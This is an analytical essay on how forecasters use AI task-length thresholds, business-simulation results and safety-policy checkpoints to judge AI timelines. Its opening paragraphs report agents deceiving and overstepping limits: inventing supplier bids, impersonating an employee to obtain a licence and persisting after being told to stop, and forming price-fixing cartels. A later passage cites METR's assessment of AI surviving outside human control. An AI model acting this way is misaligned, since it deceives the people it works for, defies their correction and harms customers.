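In 2025 Wyeth suggested another way to tell whether models were failing because they wanted different things from people. If that were the only cause, models should do capable, goal-directed things that people hadn't asked for. Wyeth saw little of this at the time, but there were many examples in 2026. Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers while setting the vending record. Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When Andon Labs caught it and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

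Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one vending run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered passing it off as "market stabilization". It sometimes reasoned that the customers weren't real, so its behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a real shop.

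These cases make the motivation explanation more plausible than it was in 2025, but Fable 5's results count against it. In a competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it finished last. It also earned less than Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine without rivals. Fable 5 was evidently motivated enough to break rules for profit, so weak motivation is a poor explanation for its low earnings.

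Wiblin notes that some newer models earn less because their training made them more ethical, and the simulation rewards ruthless tactics. Lower earnings in a newer model therefore don't show that it is less able. A simulation in which honest trading paid best would be a better test of competence.

Some of the shops' failures look more like forgetfulness. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's excessive orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Petersson told reporters that Mona forgets old orders when they drop out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Luna forgot a policy it had written and needed a reminder before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

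Andon Labs could test whether poor memory caused Mona's excessive orders by showing it an up-to-date list of stock and past orders every time it buys something. If the excessive orders stopped, memory was the cause. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for the 120 eggs Mona bought for a café with no way to cook them. It also only partly excuses the excessive orders, because a competent manager with a bad memory would keep a list.

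### Uneven progress

Agents improved at nearly all of these tasks, but their ability still varies greatly by type of work. Typical profit on Vending-Bench, excluding the $500 starting balance, rose about nineteenfold in a year, from $500 to $9,500. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks rose about sixteenfold over a similar period. These increases aren't comparable, because earning twice as much in a simulated year is not the same as handling a task twice as long.

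Wyeth had suspected that AI gains ability more slowly on tasks that need more agency. Progress in Pokémon fits this badly, because in little more than a year agents went from getting stuck early in the game to finishing it. The shops fit it better, but they have existed only since April 2026, and at least one opened with a model that was not the strongest available.

The difference may depend more on how clearly the work is defined and how soon the agent learns whether it succeeded than on whether the work is software. Wiblin cites GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals on these tasks about 40% of the time. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though human graders might rate Fable 5 less favorably.

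AA-Briefcase tests models on a month of office work based on thousands of disorganized files. Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard, and the model did many parts well. But a manager also has to get many connected decisions right, often without learning for weeks whether an early one was a mistake.

Nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work, so it isn't clear whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking. If one of Andon Labs' shops made a profit in competition with businesses run by people, Wiblin would take that as a major sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

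## The thresholds forecasters have proposed, from one day to several years

Wiblin is watching for a profitable AI-run shop, and Wyeth was watching for day-long software tasks. Other forecasters, and at least one AI company, have named different signs that AI is close to doing most skilled work. Most of these signs are task lengths, from two hours to a year or more. But thresholds with the same number of hours can differ greatly in the kind of task, the required success rate and what the forecaster thinks success would show.

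### Experts with a time limit

In 2023, two years before METR published its first time horizons, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested grading AI by human working time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he defined a "t-AGI" as AI that, in most kinds of mental work, "beats most human experts who are given time t". A 1-second AGI beats people at recognizing objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI beats them at exams, diagnoses and legal opinions, and a 1-day AGI at developing new apps or reviewing scientific papers. A 1-month AGI beats them at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI at basically everything. Ngo thought at the time that AI had reached the 1-second level, was close to the 1-minute level and was a couple of years from the 1-hour level.

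The time limit applies only to the people, so the AI can run for as long as it needs to, in as many copies as its owner can afford. Ngo also extended the scale to teams. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

A t-AGI is much harder to build than an agent with a time horizon of t. It has to do better than most experts at most cognitive work, while the agent only has to reach a pass mark on software tasks half the time. The definition of t-AGI has no success rate because the standard is the experts' work.

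An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the range of tasks used to measure it. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, repeats a colleague's point that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. Ho also asks why people still write their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, when AI had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. He answers that the AI lacks context, such as what the writer wants and what the writer and recipient last talked about.

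A threshold of short tasks can be demanding if it covers enough kinds of work. In a comment on Ngo's post, Kokotajlo argued that an AI able to do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, would automate large parts of AI research. He expected this to speed up research so much that AI would manage 10,000-second tasks less than a year later.

### A full working day inside an AI company

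In a late 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 6% that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, as Anthropic had predicted. Such AI would match or outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He expected that by then a weaker AI would "succeed more often than not" at tasks that take a full working day for an Anthropic research engineer who has the right skills but doesn't know much about the specific task.

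These are a company's own engineering tasks, which Greenblatt expected to be harder for AI than METR's. He halved METR's horizons to convert, so a full working day on the company's tasks corresponds to about 16 hours on METR's scale. He called this a guess and did not know how the ratio would change.

Wyeth saw day-long tasks as a reason to change sides, while Greenblatt roughly expected them from the existing trend. If AI could do tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026, Greenblatt planned to move his forecast slightly later, since progress would not have been unusually fast.

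Greenblatt also worked out the milestones Anthropic should expect if its prediction is correct. AI would succeed at most day-long tasks by March 2026 and most two-week tasks by June. By September it would complete most tasks that take many months and 90% of those that take a few weeks. It would fully automate research engineering by December, and powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. He said reaching the June milestone, together with engineers working about three times as fast, would sharply shorten his own timelines.

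OpenAI's agents were well behind this schedule. Their results on research tasks in October 2026 imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short of an eight-hour day. The gap may be smaller if OpenAI measured task length by the hours insiders would need, since Greenblatt uses the hours newcomers would need.

### Two weeks, and then projects of any size

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, suggested in early 2026 that task length might stop mattering at around 80 hours. Her argument starts from how people divide up work (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

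Several people can't usefully share a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. They could divide an eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game, but the parts would affect one another. Whoever wrote the game's rules would need to know how the graphics worked, so one person working alone would probably finish sooner.

A month-long project is easier to divide. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory panel, and a document that explains how the parts fit together may help both. Teams can and should nearly always divide projects that would take one person years.

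Cotra concludes that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour. A school test with a hundred sums, for example, is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. She suspects that most large software projects are similarly made up of tasks that take a few weeks each, though a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be an exception.

If an extreme version of this is true, agents that "can consistently do (say) 80-hour tasks" could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage, spending their two weeks dividing up the current goal, and others would do the parts. All would keep good enough records that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

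Cotra thinks splitting a long project into shorter tasks probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a feel for the bigger picture that their task lists don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this feel to carry it out might itself take two months. That is about 330 working hours, so an agent limited to 80-hour tasks could not do the dividing. The threshold for projects of any size would then depend on the longest piece of planning that nobody can split.

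On the other hand, agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would. Cotra thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects. By early 2026, agents had written a browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run). Each would take a person weeks or months, but both had very precise specifications. On Greenblatt's large projects, the agents were poor at choosing priorities, which would be much of the job of Cotra's manager agents.

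Much also depends on what "consistently" means. A six-month project contains thirteen two-week parts. If every part must succeed, agents that get each one right 80% of the time will finish about one project in 18, and at 95% they will finish about half. They can retry a failed part if they notice the failure, but in METR's repeated runs, agents that failed a task once often failed it every time.

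Ngo had made a similar argument about much longer projects. He thought people could almost always divide work that takes more than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A year of work is 25 times as long as Cotra's 80 hours, or about 4.6 doublings. Even at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, agents would take well over a year to progress from 80-hour tasks to year-long ones.

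Ho points out that if work could be split into tasks of any length, however short, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the entire economy. He calls this absurd, because each split creates context that the workers have to pass on and makes it harder to tell which part caused a failure. Cotra agrees that this is a problem when the tasks take an hour. They would disagree only if Ho thinks these problems are still large when the tasks take two weeks, and nobody has measured whether they are.

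Some work may be impossible to split into shorter tasks of any length. In a comment on Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described spending a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. He developed a set of concepts specific to this device, and by the end, if someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences and start on solutions. If eight people had each done a week of that work, probably none of them would have gained the same understanding.

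Byrnes thought language models would never do such work without new algorithms, but might soon summarize a 10,000-page book, which also takes a person about a month. Ngo agreed that AI would not learn to do all month-long tasks at once, though he expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise think. He also doubted that an AI's summary would soon be as good as one an expert had spent a month on.

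If Cotra is right, a person's working hours also become a poor measure of difficulty for tasks longer than a few weeks. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring the calendar time that a large team would need. The two figures were nearly the same for METR's tasks at the time, which took up to about 20 hours. But if a project takes one person two years and a team one month, agents that can do everything a team does in a month would have a two-year horizon on METR's scale. The measured horizon could rise sharply without a similar gain in ability, and agents could pass all the longer thresholds in quick succession.

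### A working month

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours, at a 50% success rate. Their central date was mid-2029, or 2027 and perhaps even late 2026 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. They wanted to estimate when AI might produce large economic value on its own or be able to cause a catastrophe.

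Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because of Ngo's list of what a 1-month AGI could do, such as founding start-ups, writing large applications and making new discoveries. They acknowledge that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as 1-month AGI, but they expect an agent with that horizon to be quite capable in general, because AI's abilities in different areas have tended to improve together.

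The other reason was that new employees start to become useful after about a month. An agent that can work for that long might learn about a company as a new employee does, and could then also do tasks that require inside knowledge. This would remove much of the difference between newcomers' hours and insiders' hours. But METR's tasks need little inside knowledge, so an agent could complete month-long versions of them without having to learn from colleagues.

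Greenblatt thinks forecasts come out too early if they assume that AI will fully automate engineering once it reliably does tasks several months long. METR compares agents with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. AI has often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. He also expects full automation to require many skills that moderately long tasks seldom need. Even then, he thinks powerful AI might take another one to four years.

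Greenblatt estimates that if partial automation made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", bases its Automated Coder milestone on a company's staffing choice, not on a number of hours. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when a company developing AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI to write software. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that this company is the leading AI company.

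The company has to compare two losses, and it prefers to lose its engineers when

value of the AI without the engineers > value of the engineers without the AI

The Automated Coder milestone depends on whether AI can do software engineering by itself, not on how much it speeds up the work. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software a year without AI, the AI would produce 120 without them, and together they produce 400. The company would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so the Automated Coder has arrived, even though laying off the engineers would cut output by 70%. If they instead produced 1,000 units together, but the AI alone could produce only 50, the company would rather keep the engineers. The Automated Coder would not have arrived, even though AI had made the engineers ten times as productive.

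No company is likely to face this choice, so outsiders would have to judge what a company would do. The closest evidence so far is OpenAI's small poll, in which nearly all the researchers preferred its newest model to one extra engineer. But a company that would choose the model over one new hire might still refuse to lose all its existing engineers.

To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project converts that milestone into a time horizon at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo cut this horizon from three years to one in early 2026. The group has a separate milestone for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, most of which an Automated Coder could still do poorly.

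The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's threshold is an AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, about as well as a competent manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people about missing invoices. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, had found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models, and had lengthened his timelines as a result of the experience.

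The job takes about a week, but it tests many abilities that METR's tasks don't. The agent has to notice that something is missing, work out who has it and keep asking until it arrives. Kokotajlo thought an AI able to do this would come around the same time as a superhuman coder, though he wasn't sure whether the job was closer to a week-long or a month-long task.

### Task lengths in safety policies

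AI companies have also used task length to decide when to take more precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a checkpoint for AI that could autonomously do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The hours refer to how long a human expert in the field would take, according to an appendix. Neither passage gives a success rate.

Anthropic used the checkpoint mainly to identify models that had not reached either of the policy's two thresholds for automated AI research. The first threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The second was AI progress so fast that one year would bring as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour tasks could not have reached either threshold, so it could test for that easier ability first.

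By the time a model passed the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its security standard against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It would also publish an update and start testing for the full thresholds. It did not promise to stop training or releasing models.

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, similar abilities would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company made these abilities a checkpoint instead, saying it no longer believed they required those safeguards. A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called this a downgrade and complained that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the changes gives no argument for its new conclusion.

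The old threshold also required an unusually low success rate. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a model crossed Anthropic's early boundary for autonomy if it passed at least half of the listed tasks at least one time in ten. Its average success rate could therefore be as low as 5%. By METR's formula, with the steeper slope from the earlier worked example, an agent that passes eight-hour tasks one time in ten has a 50% horizon of about 37 minutes. A low success rate makes sense for an early warning, because an agent that can do something once in ten tries may soon do it regularly.

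On METR's tasks, the best agents reached a two-hour horizon in 2025 and passed eight hours the following winter. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, still could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

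Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed any mention of hours from its threshold for automated AI research. Under the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can cross the threshold in two ways. First, it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. Second, AI progress could double in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second way also requires that automation is plausibly a major cause of the increase and that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

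Anthropic has had to clarify the second route twice. In April it explained that the overall rate of progress must double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that constant or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR roughly estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed. That is close to this second condition, but Anthropic's threshold covers AI's abilities overall.

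Evaluators have also used task length to judge risk. In November 2025 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected that, in the worst case, the company's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to obtain money and computers and survive outside human control.

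Part of METR's reasoning was that people can't work ten times as fast if reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. METR thought review took that long in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would probably require AI that needs very little checking. It also noted that agents able to solve hard hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking vending machines or organizing parties.

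### The thresholds compared

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is about METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and an assumed 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 2.4 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold of T hours is log₂(T / 12) at 50% success and log₂(T / 2.4) at 80%. For Greenblatt's working day, T is 16 hours under his conversion.

| Threshold | Proposed by | Success rate | Kind of task | Proposed as a sign of | Doublings, 50% | Doublings, 80% |
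|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 hours | Anthropic, policy of 2025 | Not stated | Wide range of software tasks | Need to test for automated AI research | Passed | Up to 1.7 |
| 8 to 16 hours | Wyeth, 2025 | 50% by default | Realistic software tasks | Short timelines | Up to 0.4 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Full working day | Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | More than half | A company's own engineering tasks | Progress on trend | 0.4 | 2.7 |
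| 20 hours | METR, 2025 | 50% | Software benchmark | Ability still below catastrophic risk | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| One week (40 hours) | A reader replying to Wyeth, 2025 | "Often" | Messy software tasks, with questions | Competent agency | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 80 hours | Cotra, Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | "Consistently" | Software tasks | Projects of any size | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| One month (167 hours) | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% | Software benchmark | Large economic value, possible catastrophe | 3.8 | 6.1 |
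| 1-month AGI | Ngo, 2023 | Better than most experts | Most cognitive tasks | Start-ups, scientific discoveries | No conversion | No conversion |
| A small business's taxes | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025 | As good as a competent manager | One complete office job | Humanlike work | 1.7 if a week's work | 4.1 if a week's work |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project, 2026 | None | All of a company's software engineering | Automated coding | 7.4 if one year | 9.7 if one year |
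| All research staff, or doubled progress | Anthropic, policy of 2026 | None | AI research | Rapid self-improvement | No conversion | No conversion |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings to every threshold, as much as making the task five times longer. It adds 3.3 doublings if the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon, as with the flatter slope in the earlier example. Cotra's threshold of 80 hours at 80% success is therefore further away than METR's threshold of one month at 50%, although the task is half as long.

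Agents have improved since Opus 4.6. If progress matched METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they had completed 2.5 of the doublings in the 50% column by November. Their 50% horizon would then be just under 80 hours on tasks like METR's, 1.3 doublings short of a month. The 80% column is less certain, because the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures hardly changed over roughly the same period.

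Anthropic's old checkpoint came well before the dangers it was meant to warn of, which is reasonable for a threshold that only triggers more testing. The same task length would be a poor reason to conclude that AGI is near. Greenblatt's threshold of a working day is less likely than a benchmark score to be reached too early, because it is based on real work, but outsiders can't measure it. Even the company could measure it incorrectly if it counted only the tasks its engineers chose to give to agents.

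If large projects divide as easily as Cotra's argument assumes, METR's one-month threshold is too high, because teams of agents will already be completing such projects before agents reach it. If they don't, the 80-hour threshold is too low. Either threshold could also be too low if, as Greenblatt argued, agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

Patel's tax job would be hard to do without competent agency, though an accounting company could make it much easier by collecting every receipt and invoice in one place. This threshold could also come too late for someone worried about AI speeding up AI research. As Abram argued, AI could do that while it was still bad at office work.

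The Automated Coder can also come late, because AI can make engineers far more productive before it can replace them. Anthropic's current threshold is probably the least likely to cause a false alarm, but it may give the least warning. A company can measure a doubling in the rate of progress only after the faster progress has been going on for a while.

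## How crossing a threshold changes a forecast

A threshold can settle an argument only if people say beforehand how much they will change their forecasts when AI passes it. Wyeth promised to assign short timelines a probability of at least 75% if competent agency appeared. A consistent forecaster also needs a probability for short timelines if agents stall, and an estimate of how likely agents are to pass the threshold. The forecaster's current probability for short timelines should be the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

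Suppose short timelines are 75% likely if agents pass the 8-to-16-hour test and 10% likely if they don't, and the chance of passing is 40%. (Only the 75% comes from Wyeth.) Today's probability must then be

P(short timelines) = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36

Someone who accepts those three figures but puts short timelines at 20% today has made a mistake somewhere.

It is easier to see how much the crossing is worth in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Today's odds are 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. After a crossing they are 0.75/0.25, or 3, which is about five times higher. By Bayes' rule, this factor equals the chance of a crossing if short timelines are right, divided by the chance of a crossing if they are wrong:

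(0.30 / 0.36) / (0.10 / 0.64) = 0.83 / 0.16 ≈ 5.3

So this forecaster thinks agents have an 83% chance of passing if short timelines are right and a 16% chance if they are wrong. Ruthenis has argued that agents could pass METR's tasks without being able to do an engineer's job, and so would dispute the 16%. If we raise it to 50% and again start from a 36% probability of short timelines, the crossing multiplies the odds by only 1.7 and raises that probability to 48%. Two people who agree about today's probability can therefore disagree widely after seeing the same result.

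A forecaster should also update less when the measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 left roughly a five in six chance that its horizon was above eight hours. With the original figures, a forecaster should have moved to about 64% (five sixths of 75% plus one sixth of 10%), and the rest of the way to 75% as better measurements came in.

Cole Wyeth's promise was a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts this with a causal forecast, which people need when choosing a policy because it estimates what the policy would bring about. A conditional forecast is enough for a crux, since nobody thinks a high METR score brings AGI closer by itself. But it can fail if the score rises for an unusual reason, such as a company training its models specifically for METR's tasks. In 2025 Wyeth worried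 about giving companies this measure as a target. A commenter who seemed to work at one of them replied that the company cared about long tasks for its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark.

### Expecting the crossing

Suppose another forecaster accepts the same 75% and 10% but is 95% sure that agents will cross the threshold. That forecaster should put short timelines at about 72%. A crossing would add about three percentage points, while a stall would subtract more than sixty. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss must balance, because otherwise the forecaster could predict which way the forecast would move on average and should have moved it already.

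Kokotajlo was closer to this position than Wyeth was. He had said that a stall would lengthen his timelines significantly, so his forecast could change most if AI systems failed the test.

Even an expected crossing can surprise a forecaster by coming early. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. On a steady path to 24 hours, agents would have reached 12 hours around July, but Opus 4.6 reached it in February. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours. At METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to just under 90 by the end of the year, much closer to her new guess than to her old one.

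An event can shorten a forecast even if it happens when expected. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a milestone by December and it happens in December, they can rule out all the later dates they had allowed for. Greenblatt made this point in a footnote for Redwood Research. His timelines were long partly because many separate things might go slowly, so when one of them moves at the speed he thought most likely, his forecast gets shorter.

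### From a task length to a date

Bayes' rule shows how much to change a forecast, but it doesn't produce a year. To estimate one, the AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress up to and beyond a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI.

The original version used METR's horizons to work out how capable an AI would have to be. Its inputs were the present horizon, the time it takes to double, whether later doublings come faster, and the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success. The model relates horizons to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, rather than extending the trend directly over calendar time. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster and the later horizons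 arrive sooner.

A much simpler calculation shows the effect of each assumption. It starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and treats a year of work as 2,000 hours. The lower row assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| | Horizon of one year (9.7 doublings) | Horizon of three years (11.3 doublings) |
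|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 39 months, May 2029 | 45 months, November 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 26 months, April 2028 | 28 months, June 2028 |

Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one because, according to the AI Futures Project, Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The cut moves the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder about six months earlier if the horizon doubles at a steady pace, but only about two months earlier if doublings get faster.

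The group also shortened its estimates of the doubling time, and that probably mattered more. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 15 months over ten doublings, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Both men's forecast dates moved about a year and a half closer, although only Kokotajlo is recorded as having lowered the required horizon.

The forecast depends most on whether doublings get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon passes every length, even a million years, by June 2029.

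### The argument over the curve

In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in physics, criticized an earlier version of this forecast, which the group had published with "AI 2027". titotal argued that a curve of this shape makes the starting point almost irrelevant. The simple calculation above has the same problem. An AI with an 80% horizon of one second could hardly do anything, yet it would take about 36 months to reach a one-year horizon, only 11 months longer than Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, it would take seven and a half years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that several very different curves would fit about as well.

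Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but still thought doublings would get faster. The usual argument is that a person who can do a one-year project can often do a two-year one, because they already have the skills to recover from whatever goes wrong. Greenblatt similarly argues that an AI agent that is general enough and keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on a task of any length, so each doubling must eventually become easier than the last. He thinks this has already started on software that is easy to test and needs few new ideas.

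This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. The date depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is, and neither follows from this argument. Greenblatt's example also comes from the tasks where mistakes are easiest to recover from.

By August the AI Futures Project had largely conceded that task length was a weak basis for forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the method as serviceable but with huge weaknesses. People disagree strongly about how the trend in task length bends, so they get vastly different dates. It is also unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

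The group now prefers to start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The wait is then

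5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028.

This method makes the endpoint easier to estimate but the starting point harder. A METR study had found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because the developers who expected most from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff who were surveyed put their own uplift at 4 on average. The formula gives May 2029 if the starting point is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. In July Kwa argued that individual researchers at Anthropic were probably working more than twice as fast, because the company said each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. That supports Kokotajlo's figure, or a somewhat higher one.

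The group also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three of its methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

Kwa had published a simpler model in February. It builds on the AI Futures Model but has only eight parameters, and according to METR's *Notes* it predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. In Kwa's model the automated share, f, gets ever closer to 100% without reaching it, and people do what is left. If the automated part takes almost no time, people who spend all their time on the remainder get through

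1 / (1 − f)

times as much work. This is twice as much when AI does half the work, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Because automation is never complete, the model doesn't need to know which task length would complete it, so it avoids the guess that Kokotajlo changed. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, and 2032 is best read as a date for very fast progress even if AI never replaces researchers entirely.

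### What forecasters did in the spring

Wyeth conceded a bet about task lengths to Kokotajlo after METR published its figure for Opus 4.6. Wyeth has since changed sides and now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though with a good chance that AGI takes far longer. That is slightly less confident than the 75% Wyeth had promised, but it is a stricter claim, because Wyeth had counted ten years as short.

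Wyeth had expected for a couple of months to lose but was still surprised by the score. Wyeth said it was not the main reason for the change of mind, some of which had happened well before. In 2025 Wyeth had already admitted to underestimating how far companies could improve models by training them to reason in words. Wyeth also kept some old views, including that it would be hard to get models to reason in streams of numbers, the point that started the argument under "AI 2027". The crossing confirmed a change that was already under way, and Wyeth revised research plans as well as forecasts, choosing work that could produce results sooner.

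Other forecasters put figures on the change.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Median date for an Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% |
| Cotra | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2026 | 10% | About 10% |

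Greenblatt's change multiplies his odds by a little over two, much less than the factor of five in the example. Besides METR's chart, his reasons were that three Anthropic and OpenAI models in a row had beaten his expectations, agents had finished enormous software projects, and he expected companies to spend much more on training in 2026. He weighed these against the agents' poor judgment. His median date for AI becoming more valuable than all human AI researchers combined was still early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

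Planned Obsolescence is the clearest case of a forecaster separating task length from what it is supposed to predict. Cotra quadrupled her forecast for task length but kept her January estimate of a 10% chance of full automation. Other forecasters had since told her that 10% seemed high, and the new result persuaded her to keep it. She thought AI was still behind people in research judgment and creativity, which full automation would also need. But for the first time, she knew of no solid trend that ruled out full automation that same year.

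Wiblin had changed his mind twice by then. According to Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Wiblin thought at the start of 2026 that AI was in a slump, then decided he had been wrong. Anthropic's revenue, METR's chart and programmers' reactions to Claude Opus 4.5 all contributed to that reversal. But he distrusts simple extrapolation. For example, extending the revenue trend would make Anthropic's income equal to the world's output by early 2028, which can't happen. He is also still waiting for an AI to run a shop at a profit.

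By August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that one would not arrive until 2070 or later. These dates assume companies move as fast as they technically can.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The largest revisions came in November 2026 and had little to do with task length. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

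METR's main measurement was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic has its own version of the index, but METR could include three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the company had released. From October 2025, METR's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it counted the unreleased models.

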